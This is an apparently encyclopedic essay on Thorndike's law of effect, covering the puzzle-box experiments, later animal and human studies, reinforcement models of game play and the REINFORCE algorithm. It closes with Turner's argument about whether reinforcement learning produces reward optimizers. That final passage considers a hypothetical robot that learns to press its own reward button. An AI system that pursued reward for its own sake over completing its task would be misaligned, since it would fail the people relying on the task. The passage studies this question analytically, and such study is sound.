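# Thorndike's law of effect, from puzzle boxes to debates about reward in AI

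## Thorndike's puzzle boxes and the law he drew from them

The law of effect is a principle about how animals and people learn from the consequences of what they do. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike (1874–1949) based it on experiments with cats, dogs and chicks that he published in 1898, and he gave it its best-known wording in 1911. According to the law, an animal becomes more likely to repeat an action in a given situation if satisfaction followed it there before, and less likely if discomfort did.

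Many AI systems, including large language models, are trained partly by a rule of the same form as Thorndike's. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, a scoring process gives its behaviour a number called the reward, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The algorithm does this by adjusting the policy, usually a neural network, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. In animal experiments, by contrast, "reward" means the food or other good that follows a response. The field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes a learner that must discover by trying which actions bring the most reward. The Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *Of Mice, Men, and Machines* traces the method back to Thorndike's cats.

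The law of effect is central to a current dispute in AI safety. Some researchers expect a system shaped by reward to end up pursuing reward, while others reply that being shaped by reward doesn't imply having that aim. How much the law can contribute to this dispute depends on what Thorndike observed and how far his conclusions went beyond it.

### The experiments of 1898

Thorndike was 23 and had studied psychology for two years when he ran the experiments (Clark, 2019, *Comparative Psychology and the Objectification of Mind*). At the time, much of the evidence about animal minds was anecdotal. The British naturalist George Romanes had collected reports of cats that opened latched doors, and he credited the cats with reasoning that if a hand could work the latch, a paw could too. In *Animal Intelligence*, which reprints the 1898 study, Thorndike (1911) objected that such stories cover a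 single case, usually a striking one, without repetition or a record of the animal's past. He wanted a test that anyone who could tell the time could repeat.

Thorndike used boxes, most of them about 20 inches long, 15 wide and 12 high. A weight pulled the door open once the animal released the bolt. In box A, a string ran from the bolt to a wire loop that hung six inches above the floor, and a cat could get out by clawing the loop, biting it or rubbing against it. Other boxes had a wooden button to turn, a lever to press down or a thumb latch like the one in Romanes's stories. Box K required three separate acts. Thorndike put a very hungry animal inside, left food outside in plain sight and recorded how long the animal took to escape on each trial. If it failed to escape within the time he allowed, he took it out unfed. He tested twelve cats, three small dogs and a number of chicks this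 way.

A young cat in its first box clawed, bit and squeezed at everything, sometimes for eight or ten minutes without a break, and paid little attention to the food. Eventually a paw caught the loop. Over later trials the cat stopped making the useless movements, until it went to the loop as soon as it was inside. Cat 12 had 24 trials in box A. Its first eight escapes took 160, 30, 90, 60, 15, 28, 20 and 30 seconds. The next eight took 22, 11, 15, 20, 12, 10, 14 and 10 seconds, and the last eight took 8, 8, 5, 10, 8, 6, 6 and 7.

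Thorndike thought the shape of this series mattered more than its end point. A cat that suddenly grasped what the loop did would use it at once from then on, so its times would drop steeply and stay low. But cat 12's third escape took three times as long as its second, and its times kept rising and falling for most of the series. Thorndike allowed that a single success might fix the habit when the act was very simple, so a sudden drop in those cases would not prove reasoning. He found no sudden drop for complex acts in scores of records. The thumb latch results were harder for Romanes to explain. Cat 6 got out of that box in 11 of 15 trials and then failed in the last three, and a cat that had inferred how to use the latch would be very unlikely to lose that ability.

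This is strong evidence against the idea that the cats escaped by working out the mechanism. It is weaker evidence that cats cannot understand mechanisms at all, because early escape times depend a good deal on luck, as Thorndike noted, and some boxes gave a cat little to reason from. In box B1, for example, the string connecting the loop to the door ran outside, out of the cat's sight. Wolfgang Köhler, a founder of Gestalt psychology, later answered Thorndike at length. *The irreconcilability of insight* (2024) recounts his best-known case, in which chimpanzees did nothing for a while and then suddenly stacked boxes to reach hanging bananas.

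In box Z, Thorndike opened the door himself whenever the cat licked itself or, with other cats, scratched itself. The cats learned to do this, though slowly for so easy an act. Over time the lick shrank to a quick turn of the head and a flick or two of the tongue. The cats had no mechanical reason to expect licking or scratching to open the door, so box Z is perhaps the study's clearest demonstration that a consequence can strengthen whatever act comes before it.

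### Learning by watching and by being moved

If animals learn through the consequences of their own acts, they should gain little from watching another animal succeed. Thorndike placed an untrained cat behind a wire screen, where it could watch cat 2 pull a string, walk out and eat. He then tested the observer alone. Cat 7 clearly saw the act 43 times and may have seen it another 111 times. It pulled the string in two early tests but failed in all the later ones, including one that lasted 30 minutes. Cat 5 clearly saw the act 33 times and never pulled the string. Cats 3 and 6 did pull it, but cat 6 did not get faster as it watched more, and Thorndike judged that cat 3 had learned no more quickly than cats that had not watched another cat.

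The dogs did worse. Two of them clearly saw a third dog jump up, bite a cord and leave the pen, one 70 times and the other 75, but neither ever jumped at the cord when alone. Chicks succeeded in one of 13 tests, which Thorndike put down to accident.

He also moved animals' limbs through the act, taking a cat's paw, working the latch or loop with it, and letting the cat out to eat. Thorndike reports ten cases in which he guided animals that had already failed on their own, and none could do the act after 30 to 141 guided performances. Guidance saved no time with boxes that cats could solve unaided, and nearly all the cats settled on a movement of their own. For example, he turned the button with cat 6's right paw, but the cat went on to turn it with its nose.

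Thorndike also tested whether cats would learn to walk into a box on their own. Three cats repeatedly entered through the door, let themselves out and ate. They began to walk in unprompted on the 18th, 26th and 37th trials. Three others made the same escapes and got the same fish, but Thorndike dropped them in through a hole in the top. None of these had walked in by itself after 50, 60 and 75 trials. He concluded that success strengthens only movements that the animal starts itself. On this account, the animal learns a connection between a situation and an impulse to act, and remembering that it was in the box and then fed is not enough to make it go in.

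These negative results come from a handful of animals, and the ten guided cases over-represented slow learners and hard boxes because every animal had failed beforehand. Thorndike printed the opposing view of professional animal trainers, most of whom thought dogs imitate one another in at least some things. He also allowed that monkeys and apes, which he had not yet been able to test, might be exceptions.

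### The wording of 1911

Before Thorndike built his puzzle boxes, the British philosophers Herbert Spencer and Alexander Bain had both proposed that when an animal's movement happens to succeed, the resulting pleasure makes the animal more likely to repeat it (Postman, 1947, *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*). Thorndike added decades of experiments and a formal statement of the idea, which he set out in a new chapter of *Animal Intelligence*.

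According to Thorndike's 1911 law of effect, when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction will, other things being equal, become "more firmly connected with the situation" and so more likely to recur when the situation does. Responses accompanied or closely followed by discomfort will have their connections weakened. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change. Punishment therefore weakens a connection just as reward strengthens it, though Thorndike later revised the claim about punishment.

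Alongside the law of effect, Thorndike proposed the law of exercise: a response becomes more strongly connected with a situation the more often it has occurred there, and the more vigorous and lasting those occurrences were. Satisfaction plays no part in this law. Thorndike used a small calculation to show why repetition alone cannot explain learning, as other writers had hoped it could. Suppose an animal has three responses to an unpleasant situation, and only response 2 ends it. If the animal tries them in random order without repeating any, response 2 will occur twice as often as either of the others in the long run, because every series ends with it, and habit would then favour it. But animals usually repeat a response several times before they change. If this one makes each useless response six times before moving on, response 2 will occur only a third as often as response 1 or response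 3. Repetition alone would then strengthen the useless responses more than the successful one. Something has to favour the response that worked, and Thorndike concluded that effect is the primary law.

Thorndike later reduced the law of exercise to a minor role, but interest in it has since revived. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) cites it as the lesser-known companion law, under which people tend to repeat earlier actions whether or not reward followed.

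The phrase "other things being equal" covers several conditions, the plainest of which is delay. Thorndike imagines four boxes in which turning a button opens the door after 1, 5, 50 or 500 seconds. He expects that a cat would learn prompt escape fastest in the first box and would almost certainly never learn it in the fourth, but he gives no measurements. He reasons that a cat does many things in 500 seconds, and the satisfaction, when it comes, will strengthen whatever the cat has just been doing. Attention also matters. A cat that nudges the button with its nose while busy clawing at a gap learns less from the success than one attending to what its nose is doing.

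Delay also raises a puzzle about mechanism, since a consequence seems to have to act on a response that is already over. Thorndike's answer, according to Postman, was that some physical trace of the connection outlasts the response and that the satisfaction acts on this trace, though nobody in 1911 could check this.

### What counts as satisfying

The law is testable only if an observer can tell what satisfies an animal without first looking at what it has learned. Thorndike therefore defined satisfaction by behaviour rather than feelings. A satisfying state of affairs is one that the animal "does nothing to avoid" and often acts to reach or keep, while a discomforting one is a state that it commonly avoids or abandons. A satisfying state need not benefit the animal, and he gave overeating and drunkenness as examples of harmful states that satisfy people very effectively.

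Postman thought this was nearly circular. If the only evidence that fish satisfies a cat is that the cat learns to work for fish, no experiment could show a cat failing to learn from a satisfier. Thorndike's definition does allow a separate check, since one can observe in one setting whether a cat approaches fish and stays with it, and then test in another whether fish strengthens a new response. The psychologist Ernest Hilgard defended the law on these grounds. The defence is only partial, though, and Postman pointed out that Thorndike and his colleagues had made no serious attempt to run this check. Acting to reach or keep something is also often learned, so the test for satisfaction may already be a test of learning.

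Paul Meehl offered a fuller repair of the law in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950). Suppose that sunflower seeds lead hungry rats to turn right in a T-shaped maze. Calling the seeds a reinforcer so far only names what happened. B. F. Skinner had defined the term like this, as any consequence that makes the response before it more frequent, regardless of how it feels. But one can now predict that the same seeds will also strengthen lever-pressing, chain-pulling and anything else a rat can learn, which could turn out false. Meehl called the general version, that whatever reinforces one learnable response will reinforce the others, the Weak Law of Effect. His Strong Law is that all learned strengthening of responses requires such a reinforcer, a further claim that evidence for the Weak Law does not establish.

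### Two laws for all learning

In 1911, Thorndike himself aimed for something close to the strong version. He argued that the laws of effect and exercise, acting on inborn responses, account for everything that animals and people learn, and that imitation, ideas and inference are not separate causes of learning.

His main example for imitation was a child learning to talk. He argued that the child babbles and adults reward the sounds closest to words. A child with a stock of thirty syllables would have one chance in thirty of hitting on the best match for a one-syllable word, and one in nine hundred for a two-syllable word. This fit the fact that longer words are far harder for small children, which he thought direct copying could not explain. As for ideas, he observed that nobody can sneeze by thinking of sneezing, and that the thought of getting up gets a child out of bed only if training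 has joined the act to the thought. He treated reasoning as a response to one element of a situation, such as the three-sidedness of a figure, after many rewarded responses to different things that shared that element.

Thorndike's evidence about people is much thinner than his evidence from the boxes, because he reinterpreted familiar facts and reported no new experiments. He conceded that proving that ideas never produce acts directly was "a practical impossibility", and he put the burden of proof on his opponents.

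One of his own results from 1898 is also hard to reconcile with the claim. He would clap, say "I must feed those cats", and ten seconds later bring fish to the top of the cage front. After 30 to 60 trials, the cats climbed up at the signal, before he had moved. Thorndike thought at the time that the signal probably reminded them of the feeding to come, though he did not regard the test as decisive. The 1911 theory can explain such a case only by treating the idea of food as another situation to which an act has become attached.

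## Later experiments on animals and people

### Thorndike's second thoughts

Around 1930, Thorndike returned to research on learning, mostly with human subjects, and decided he had been wrong about two things. The first was the law of exercise. The best known of these experiments had blindfolded people try to draw four-inch lines hundreds of times without hearing how they had done (Hearst, 1999, *After the Puzzle Boxes*). If repetition alone strengthened responses, the lengths a person drew most often at first should have become even more common. They did not, although people improved when Thorndike told them the length of each line. He concluded that repetition matters mainly because a response has to occur before a consequence can act on it.

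Thorndike's later experiments led him to withdraw the second half of the law of effect, the claim that punishment weakens connections. He gave people multiple-choice items, each with one Spanish word and five English words, and said "right" or "wrong" after each choice. Someone guessing at random would repeat an earlier answer one time in five. People repeated "right" answers more often than that, but they did not seem to repeat "wrong" answers less often. He found much the same with chicks that chose among three alleys. One alley led to a minute in a large compartment with grain and other chicks, and the other two led to 30 seconds of confinement. The reward made chicks choose its alley more often, while confinement had little effect. Thorndike thought punishment might still help indirectly, by making behaviour more varied until the learner did something worth rewarding.

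The comparison between reward and punishment was unfair. For the chicks, half a minute alone was a mild punishment compared with the reward of a minute of food and company. For people, "right" identified the correct answer, but "wrong" still left four possibilities. Thorndike's son Robert, who ran many of the chick trials, recalled that chicks often refused to enter any alley just after confinement. His father did not count those trials, which would have hidden some of the effect of punishment.

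The one-in-five baseline is doubtful too. A later replication, *Contiguity and reinforcement factors in multiple-choice verbal learning*, also found that people repeated "wrong" answers at the chance rate. But people who got no feedback repeated their answers more often than that, so "wrong" did reduce repetition. People who got no feedback also repeated their answers more often than people who heard "right", which is awkward for the law of effect. Skinner's early experiments suggested that punishment has only temporary effects, but according to Hearst, he later accepted that severe punishment can weaken behaviour quite effectively.

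Thorndike still believed that rewards act automatically, without the learner reasoning about them. His favourite evidence was what he called the spread of effect. People guessed a number from 1 to 10 for each word on a list, and he called one guess right and the guesses around it wrong. Afterwards, the closer a wrong guess had been to the right one in the list, the more likely people were to repeat it, though they had no logical reason to. Later research confirmed this only for items that came after the right one, and psychologists now usually explain it by the similarity of neighbouring positions in the list.

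In another experiment, Thorndike asked people to pick the card with the longer lines. The lines were equal, and he said "right" whenever the chosen card had a small inkblot. Even people who insisted they were judging length came to choose the card with the inkblot. However, it is hard to show that someone is unaware of such a cue, and many researchers now doubt that these experiments did so.

### Skinner's pigeons

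B. F. Skinner replaced the puzzle box with the operant chamber, which has a lever for a rat to press or a key for a pigeon to peck, and a device that delivers food. A cat's escape from the puzzle box ended the trial, but an animal in the chamber can respond whenever it likes, and the experimenter measures how often it does. Since Skinner defined reinforcers by their effect on behavior, he did not have to judge what satisfied the animal. He told Thorndike in a 1939 letter that he had been "merely carrying on your puzzle box experiments".

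If a reinforcer works simply by coming after a response, it should strengthen even responses that did nothing to produce it. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner described testing this idea on eight hungry pigeons. A timer gave each bird five seconds of access to food every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight developed clear rituals. One turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings, another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

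Skinner argued that a bird happens to be doing something when the food arrives and so tends to do it again. That makes it more likely to be doing the same thing at the next delivery, which strengthens the act further. One bird that hopped from side to side made more than 10,000 hops after the food stopped coming. When Skinner later extinguished the hopping a second time and resumed the timed feeding, the bird began walking about the cage instead, as one might expect if chance selects the act.

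Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, kept a much closer record, noting what four pigeons did in each second between feedings. Food came either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. In the first few sessions, three of the birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening, so food coincided with this act more than with any other. By Skinner's reasoning, the act should have grown stronger. Instead it stopped abruptly, and the birds began pecking the wall around the opening. One bird made the change between its seventh and eighth sessions without having pecked in any earlier session. Once a bird had started pecking before food, it never switched to anything else. Turning and wing-flapping occurred mostly early in the interval, well before the next feeding, and Staddon and Simmelhag suspected that some of Skinner's rituals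 were of this kind.

Some researchers thought that pigeons peck before food arrives because food itself makes them peck, though they did not think this could explain every case. In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, Timberlake and Lucas (1985) found problems with both this explanation and Skinner's, which was accidental reinforcement. Their first four pigeons, fed every 15 seconds, all behaved almost identically, moving along the wall that held the food hopper, bobbing their heads and bumping the wall with their breasts. Accidental reinforcement should have produced more variety, and if food itself made the birds peck, they should have pecked the wall, but none did. When the experimenters put the hopper in the middle of the floor, pigeons circled it much as they do when foraging on the ground. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent food brings out parts of the pigeon's ordinary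 search for food, which training can modify only within limits. Skinner was not persuaded, and wrote in *Upon Further Reflection* that he had repeated his original observation many times.

A related finding is harder still to reconcile with the law. If a key lights up for a few seconds before each feeding, pigeons start to peck it, although they would get the food anyway. Williams and Williams showed in 1969 that pigeons keep pecking even when each peck turns off the light and cancels the food.

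These findings mean that an animal's way of feeding can produce, and sometimes maintain, behavior that its consequences would not explain. They do not undermine the experiments in which food depended on the response. Thorndike's cats, for example, learned to lick themselves in box Z, though they had no natural tendency to do so before a meal.

### Making the food unpleasant

In Thorndike's theory, satisfaction strengthens the connection between a situation and a response but does not become part of it. On this account, a rat trained to press a lever does not expect food. In Hearst's loose phrasing, the animal comes to "feel like" making the response. Outcome devaluation experiments test this account directly.

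Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. They then made each rat averse to one of the two kinds by injecting it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after it ate that kind. When the rats were allowed to press the lever again, but got no food, those averse to the pellets they had worked for pressed less than those averse to the free ones.

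The test had to be run without food. If pressing had still produced pellets, the rats could have found them unpleasant and gradually stopped, which is ordinary learning from consequences. Without pellets, nothing bad had ever followed a press, so a bare connection between the lever and pressing should have been as strong as before. The rats must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing produced these pellets and that these pellets were now bad, which required them to represent the outcome in some form. The illness had not simply made the rats less active or less hungry, because the comparison group had also been ill.

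The result changes with long training. In a 1982 study, Adams found that devaluation reduced lever pressing in rats that had earned 100 pellets but had little effect on rats that had earned 500. The second group behaved much as Thorndike's theory predicts, and psychologists call this kind of responding a habit. This evidence suggests that an act can at first be guided by its outcome and later become a response to the situation alone, though an observer who saw only the training sessions could not tell the difference.

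This shift has been surprisingly hard to produce in people. In one earlier study, people pressed buttons for snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they had had enough. The study reported that longer training made their choices less sensitive to this. De Wit and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, described five failed attempts to show such an effect. Two tried to replicate the snack study, two used tasks in which people learned to avoid something unpleasant, and one measured how often people mistakenly responded for rewards that had lost their value. People plainly do have habits, so a few days of practice may be too little to form one, or a laboratory test may make people more careful than usual. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that overtraining affects people as it does rats.

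### Rats that change their minds quickly

Animals that choose between two levers or keys tend to divide their time in proportion to the rewards each one yields, a pattern psychologists call matching. If one lever supplies two-thirds of the rewards, the animal spends about two-thirds of its time there. When the payoffs change, rats can adjust faster than gradual strengthening would allow.

In the usual explanation, which follows the law of effect, the animal compares the rewards it gets per minute spent on each lever and shifts towards the better one. Each lever in these experiments makes a reward available at irregular intervals and holds it until collected, so spending more time on the richer lever brings in few extra rewards and lowers the return per minute there. The two levers' returns become equal when the share of time the animal spends on each lever matches the share of rewards it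 gets from it.

Gallistel, in *Deconstructing the Law of Effect*, argues that such a process has to be slow. To get from one division of time to a very different one, the animal must try several in between and find out how much reward each brings, and a single visit to a lever is a very noisy guide to that. He and three colleagues tested this with rats that held down levers for rewarding electrical stimulation of the brain. One lever might deliver a reward every 7 seconds on average and the other every 63. Around the middle of each two-hour session, the experimenters changed the rates without any signal, sometimes reversing them.

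Across more than 100 such changes, the rats switched abruptly, often settling into the new division within five rounds of visits to the two levers and sometimes within one. The researchers ran a statistical procedure on the rewards each rat had received and found that most rats had switched as soon as there was any appreciable evidence of a change.

Gallistel concludes that the rats' rule for dividing their time between the levers never changed. In his account, this rule, called matching, is built in. It divides the animal's time according to its estimates of each lever's income, and the animal learns by updating those estimates. He notes that people and pigeons keep matching even in tasks where it earns them the least, which would be odd if consequences shaped the rule.

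The speed of the switches is strong evidence against the slow process he describes. It is weaker evidence that the rule is innate, because these rats had met many unpredictable changes and might have learned to respond quickly to them. The experiment also doesn't show how a rat first learns to press a lever, which is closer to what Thorndike studied.

### Roth and Erev's formula

Economists have turned the law of effect into a formula and tested it on people playing games for money. The best-known version comes from Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*. Each player has a number *q* for every available strategy, called its propensity. If a player uses strategy *k* in round *t* and earns a payoff *x*, its propensity grows by that amount, and the propensities of all the other strategies stay the same:

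qₖ(t + 1) = qₖ(t) + x

The probability of choosing strategy *k* is its share of the total:

pₖ(t) = qₖ(t) / Σⱼ qⱼ(t)

Suppose a player has two strategies, each with a propensity of 5, so the player chooses each with probability 0.50. The player tries the first and earns 7. Its propensity rises to 12 out of a total of 17, and its probability to 12/17, or 0.71. If both propensities had started at 50, the same payoff would have raised the probability only to 57/107, or 0.53. Propensities accumulate with experience, so learning is fast at first and then slows, as it did for Thorndike's cats. A payoff of zero changes nothing, so a strategy that fails becomes less likely only when another one succeeds. This makes the formula closer to Thorndike's revised law than to the 1911 version.

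Roth and Erev added two main refinements, forgetting and experimentation. With forgetting, the model multiplies every propensity by a number slightly below 1, such as 0.999, after each round. The current probabilities stay the same because all the propensities shrink in proportion, but the total can't grow indefinitely, so new payoffs never become negligible. With experimentation, a small part of each payoff goes to neighbouring strategies. If a player demands 7 units out of 10 and gets them, and the experimentation rate is 5%, the propensity to demand 7 grows by 6.65, and the propensities to demand 6 and 8 grow by 0.175 each. A player therefore keeps trying strategies close to the successful ones.

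They compared the model with data from three games, each of which people had played ten times against changing opponents. Standard game theory predicts that if players care only about money, one side will take nearly everything in all three games.

- In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing.
- In the market game, usually nine buyers bid for one object, and the seller accepts or rejects the highest bid.
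- In the best-shot game, two players in turn decide how much to contribute to a shared good, and only the larger contribution counts. The theory predicts that the first player will contribute nothing and leave the second to pay.

People's behaviour moved quickly towards the prediction in the market and best-shot games. By the tenth round of the market game, about 40% to 70% of bids were at the highest feasible prices, depending on the country. In the ultimatum game, the most common demand in the first round was half the money in all four countries. By the tenth round, it was still half in the United States and Slovenia, but it had risen to 60% in Israel and was split between 55% and 60% in Japan.

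Simulations that started from people's first choices reproduced this pattern. In the model, the ultimatum game result arises because the two players learn at different speeds. If the first player demands 9 units out of 10, the second player gains only 1 by accepting, so the propensity to accept grows slowly. The first player gets nothing when a demand of 9 is rejected but 6 when a demand of 6 is accepted, and so soon stops making extreme demands. The second player then has few chances to learn to accept them.

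The result is impressive for such a simple rule, but it has limits. The differences between countries were already in the starting propensities, which Roth and Erev took from the data and the model did not explain. They also found that versions of the model with very different long-run behaviour gave similar results over the first hundred rounds, and they doubted that their subjects were using these rules. In the market game, where everyone learned the winning price, they had the model strengthen the winning bid for all the buyers, including those who had bid something else, which goes beyond Thorndike's law because the law covers only what the learner has done.

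Erev and Roth (1998), *Predicting How People Play Games*, tested the model more broadly. They used a new experiment of their own and every experiment they could find with at least 100 rounds of a game whose only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each player should choose at random with particular probabilities. To avoid fitting the model to the results it was meant to predict, they predicted each experiment using settings estimated from the others. Even a version with one adjustable number consistently predicted play better than the equilibrium did. Adding forgetting and experimentation improved the predictions, but so did letting players reason more about their opponents.

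### Learning from choices not made

The main alternatives to the Roth–Erev model assume that people also learn from strategies they did not use. In fictitious play, a player keeps track of what the opponent has done and favours whatever would have paid best against it. Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho combined the two approaches in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games* (1999). In their model, the strategy a player chose is strengthened by its payoff, and every other strategy is strengthened by a fraction of what it would have earned. The model can reduce to simple reinforcement when that fraction is zero and can behave like fictitious play when it is one. Across three sets of experiments, they generally estimated the fraction at about one half. The combined model usually did better than either simpler model, though fictitious play did better in some games where one player's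 gain is the other's loss.

Earlier researchers had picked the games in the 1998 test, and the equilibrium's predictions were much worse for some researchers' games than for others'. For *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations* (2007), Erev, Roth and colleagues therefore generated 40 games at random. Each pair of players played one game 500 times for prizes of four cents. The researchers tuned the models on 30 of the games and used them to predict play in the other 10. They then asked how many pairs of people one would have to watch playing a game to predict a new pair's choices as accurately as a model did.

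| Model | First 100 rounds | All 500 rounds | Last 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | 37.4 | 13.6 | 12.7 |
| Fictitious play (best version) | 7.1 | 13.6 | 107.1 |
| Camerer and Ho | 7.0 | 8.7 | 15.4 |
| Equilibrium | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The reinforcement model here is related to the 1995 model but uses a different formula to turn propensities into choices. It predicted better early on, and fictitious play predicted better once players had experience. These scores exaggerate the differences among the learning models, however. Over all 500 rounds, the average squared error was 0.0274 for both reinforcement and fictitious play, 0.0284 for Camerer and Ho's model, and 0.0572 for the equilibrium. Camerer and Ho's model had fitted the first 30 games best, but its extra adjustable parameters did not help it predict new games. *Self-tuning experience weighted attraction learning in games*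 describes a later version with fewer parameters that predicted new games as well as the original.

Models that disagree about how people learn can predict nearly the same choices. If a reinforcement model fits the data well, people's play changes roughly as the law of effect predicts, but the fit is only weak evidence that people learn by strengthening rewarded choices. Experimenters can test the mechanism better by changing what players are told. Players who see only their own payoffs, and don't know what the alternatives would have paid, have much less information than the rival models assume, but they can still learn by simple reinforcement.

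## What reward does in AI training, and the argument built on it

### From the law of effect to REINFORCE

Sutton and Barto trace reinforcement learning to two main lines of work that ran separately for decades. One was the psychology of trial and error, including Thorndike's law. The other was optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system to maximise or minimise some measure of its behaviour, which Richard Bellman and others developed in the 1950s. Before the two merged in the late 1980s, Harry Klopf had proposed that single neurons adjust their connections by a local version of the law of effect. A group at the University of Massachusetts, which Sutton joined as a graduate student, set out to find whether the idea was new and worth pursuing.

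The two lines describe reward differently. In the psychology, reward is an event that changes the learner, while in control theory it is a quantity to maximise. REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient algorithm, fits both descriptions. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, considered networks that choose their outputs at random, with probabilities that depend on the input and on adjustable numbers called weights. After each trial, the algorithm changes every weight *w* by

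Δw = α × (r − b) × ∂ ln π(a) / ∂w

Here α is the step size, *r* is the reward, *b* is a baseline, often a running average of past rewards, and π(a) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took. The last factor, the gradient, measures how much a small increase in the weight would raise the logarithm of that probability. If the reward exceeds the baseline, each weight moves in the direction that makes the action more likely in that situation, and if the reward is below the baseline, each weight moves the other way.

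Take a policy with two actions and no input. It stores a preference *h* for each action and turns the preferences into probabilities:

π(1) = exp(h₁) / (exp(h₁) + exp(h₂))

Both preferences start at 0, so each action has probability 0.50. If the policy takes action 1, the gradient is 0.50 for h₁ and −0.50 for h₂. With a step size of 1, a reward of 1 and a baseline of 0, h₁ rises to 0.50 and h₂ falls to −0.50, which raises the probability of action 1 to 0.73. If the reward is instead 0 and the baseline 0.5, h₁ falls to −0.25 and h₂ rises to 0.25, which lowers the probability of action 1 to 0.38.

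A reward below the baseline weakens the response, which restores the half of the 1911 law that Thorndike withdrew. The Roth–Erev model has no counterpart to this, since a payoff of zero changes nothing in that model. Without a baseline, and with rewards of only 0 or 1, one simple form of REINFORCE becomes an older rule called linear reward-inaction, in which failure leaves the probabilities unchanged, as in Thorndike's revised law.

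Williams proved that the average change in the weights points in a direction that increases expected reward. Training therefore tends to increase reward, which fits the view from control theory. But the policy need not observe or represent the reward. In the formula, *r* scales the change to the weights after the action, and it is not one of the inputs the network used to choose that action.

When the reward comes only at the end of an episode, the algorithm adds up the gradients from all the steps and multiplies the sum by that one reward. The stored gradients serve the same purpose as the physical trace that Thorndike thought must outlast a response. After an episode whose reward exceeds the baseline, the update favours everything the policy did in it, including useless acts. Over many episodes, the useless acts gain nothing on average because they occur in poor episodes as well as good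 ones, while behaviour that regularly accompanies reward persists.

### Going with reward and causing it

A learner that varies its acts at random is in effect running an experiment, so an act that regularly goes with reward usually causes it. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory, describes a case where an act goes with a larger reward without causing it. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if a reliable predictor expected the player to take only the opaque box, and nothing if the predictor expected the player to take both. The predictor fills the boxes before the player chooses.

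Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't change what is in the opaque box and the second box adds $1,000 either way. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that gives the best evidence of a good outcome, which here is taking one box, because doing so is very good evidence that the million is there. Philosophers still disagree. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that taking both is rational, including in versions of the problem that someone could set up in practice.

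Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, asked what a learner following the law of effect would do over a series of such problems, all similar in structure. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box has averaged $990,000, since the million was there in 99 cases out of 100. Taking both has averaged $11,000, the certain $1,000 plus a 1% chance of the million. The learner therefore comes to take one box. Oesterheld shows that learning this way leads in general to the choices of evidential decision theory, and calls the proof trivial. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) describes another theory of learning, for learners with limited computing power, that also leads to taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

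Even if the predictor were right only 51% of the time, taking one box would average $510,000 and taking both would average $491,000. A learner would need many more trials to notice the difference than with a nearly perfect predictor.

The result holds only if the learner meets the problem repeatedly, tries both choices and receives the payoff each time. If it also saw inside the opaque box after every choice, it could work out what the other choice would have paid, as in the models of Camerer and Ho. Taking both boxes would then pay $1,000 more on every trial, and a learner that gave full weight to such comparisons would move towards taking both.

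What the predictor predicts also matters. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies a predictor that knows the policy's probabilities but can't foresee which act the policy will draw from them. In the paper's version of the problem, which uses smaller sums, a policy that takes one box 90% of the time earns an average of 9 when it takes one box and 14 when it takes both. Taking both boxes earns more than taking one under any fixed policy, even though always taking one earns 10 and always taking both earns only 5. The paper proves that learners can't settle on one box in this problem if they estimate the value of each act, keep exploring and increasingly favour the act with the highest estimate. REINFORCE has a similar weakness, since Williams's proof assumes that the reward for a given act in a given situation doesn't shift as the policy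 changes.

This shows that a learner can come to favour an act because it accompanies reward, without understanding why it does. A learner can acquire the habit of taking one box even if it has no notion of a predictor or of money, though this doesn't settle which choice is rational.

### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner used this view of reward to argue that training is unlikely to produce a reward optimizer. Turner defines this as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Many people in the field, including Turner, had assumed that a very capable system trained by reinforcement learning would try to maximise its reward.

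The argument starts from what reward does to a learner. When someone goes out for pizza with friends, the taste triggers reward in the brain. Learning then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite, such as thinking that the pizza shop is nearby or deciding to take out a wallet at the till. Those thoughts are mostly about pizza and friends, and few, if any, are about reward.

Turner next imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's routines for spotting rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot works out that the button drives its training. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more inclined to do so again, but nothing in its history has given it a reason to want that.

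If the robot had already been acting on thoughts like "this will bring reward", the button would have strengthened those as well, and Turner accepts that this could produce a reward optimizer. But he asks why the robot would have such thoughts early in training. If it always worked in a blue room, it could just as well have acted on thoughts about keeping the walls blue, yet nobody expects it to end up pursuing blue walls.

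One possible objection is that training should favour policies that aim at reward, because it selects for policies that earn high reward. Turner replies that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever goes with it. Suppose an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then favours reaching the goal and reaching red things as strongly as getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but people do not make that their overriding aim.

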